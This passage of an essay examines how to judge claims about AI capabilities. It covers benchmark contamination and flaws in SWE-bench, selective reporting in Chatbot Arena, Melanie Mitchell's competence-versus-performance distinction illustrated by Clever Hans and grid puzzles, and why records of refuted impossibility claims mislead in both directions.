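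Other problems remain unsolved. Researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, as Aaronson notes, but nobody has yet proved P ≠ NP itself. Another open question is about elliptic curves, which are equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. The rank of such a curve measures how rich its supply of solutions in fractions is, and nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit. By the arithmetic above, the lack of an answer so far is very weak evidence that machines will never find one.

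### Whether the tests measure what they seem to

Most evidence of AI progress comes from benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, rather than from famous open problems. Landgrebe and Smith argue that many benchmark scores are unreliable. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix. Leading models scored nearly 80 per cent, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores because some models could reproduce the official solutions from memory. The problems and solutions had been public, so they had probably ended up in the training data.

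OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. These flaws made the models look worse than they were, while leaked solutions had the opposite effect. The 59.4 per cent figure may not hold for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems on the basis that a model had failed them.

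Leading models at first scored only about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, which its makers designed to be harder to leak. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of the drop came from longer and harder tasks. They also say that some companies privately entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. Even if all the versions were equally good, the luckiest one would score above its true level.

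These are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but Landgrebe and Smith themselves say it would be a mistake to treat them as support for their impossibility thesis. A faulty test leaves open whether the machine has the ability. New proofs of open problems also avoid the main weakness that Landgrebe and Smith describe, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had found. It may still have borrowed more from earlier work than its makers acknowledge.

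### Right answers without the ability, and the reverse

Psychologists distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applies this distinction to AI in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a talk she gave in 2025. Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1904 an official commission judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans succeeded only when his questioner knew the answer and Hans could clearly see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

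Mitchell and her colleagues looked for something similar in AI models. They used simple puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids change according to a rule and applies it to a new grid. They asked for the rule as well as the answer. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. The models received the colours as code numbers, and one based its rule on arithmetic with those numbers. Counting only correct grids would therefore have overestimated how well the models grasped the ideas behind the puzzles.

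It is just as easy to conclude wrongly from a failure that a system lacks an ability. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its size. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months don't search for a hidden toy, and he concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers suggested that the babies may know this but forget the toy, or may be unable to coordinate the movements needed to reach it. Similarly, a model that fails to list a thousand moves of the Tower of Hanoi may still have a correct method for solving it, as the programs that Lawsen obtained suggest.

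Enthusiasts can abuse the distinction by blaming every failure on the test, and sceptics by attributing every success to a trick. Pfungst avoided this by testing Hans in situations where a horse that could calculate would behave differently from one that was reading faces. Mitchell complains that AI researchers seldom do the same.

### The opposite induction

Many claims about what machines can never do have turned out to be wrong. Concluding from them that all the others are wrong too is also scientific induction from a poor sample. Trials can refute a claim that machines will never do X, but they can never confirm it, because a later attempt might succeed. Suppose that people make a hundred such claims and ninety are true. Once machines have refuted the other ten, the record contains ten claims settled by trial, all of them false. It would look the same if the remaining ninety were also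 false but harder to refute.

The order in which claims are refuted also matters, because engineers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the remaining ones are probably harder. Companies also announce successes more readily than failures. When AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems, one could reasonably ask whether they were solving only the ones that happened to suit them. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that such selection can't explain the Riemann hypothesis, because people had for decades named it as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected to wait until 2035.

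That is a good reply for one problem, and it suggests that forecasters have recently been too cautious. But optimists have also been wrong. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a machine from a human after five minutes. Good evidence of a machine that could do this came only in 2025, when Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations.

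Vague wording makes both records hard to judge. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics say after each success that nobody doubted it, then name something else that AI has not yet done. His complaint is fair when the same people did doubt it. But someone who said in 2015 that machines would never "really reason" may have meant something that no proof or chess game could refute, so we shouldn't count that claim as refuted just because machines now prove theorems.

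Some claims of impossibility have also held up. No single-layer perceptron has computed exclusive-or, and no *n*-gram model with a fixed *n* has learned to add numbers of every length. Both limits have been proved, so the fact that systems have overcome other supposed limits is no reason to expect them to overcome these.
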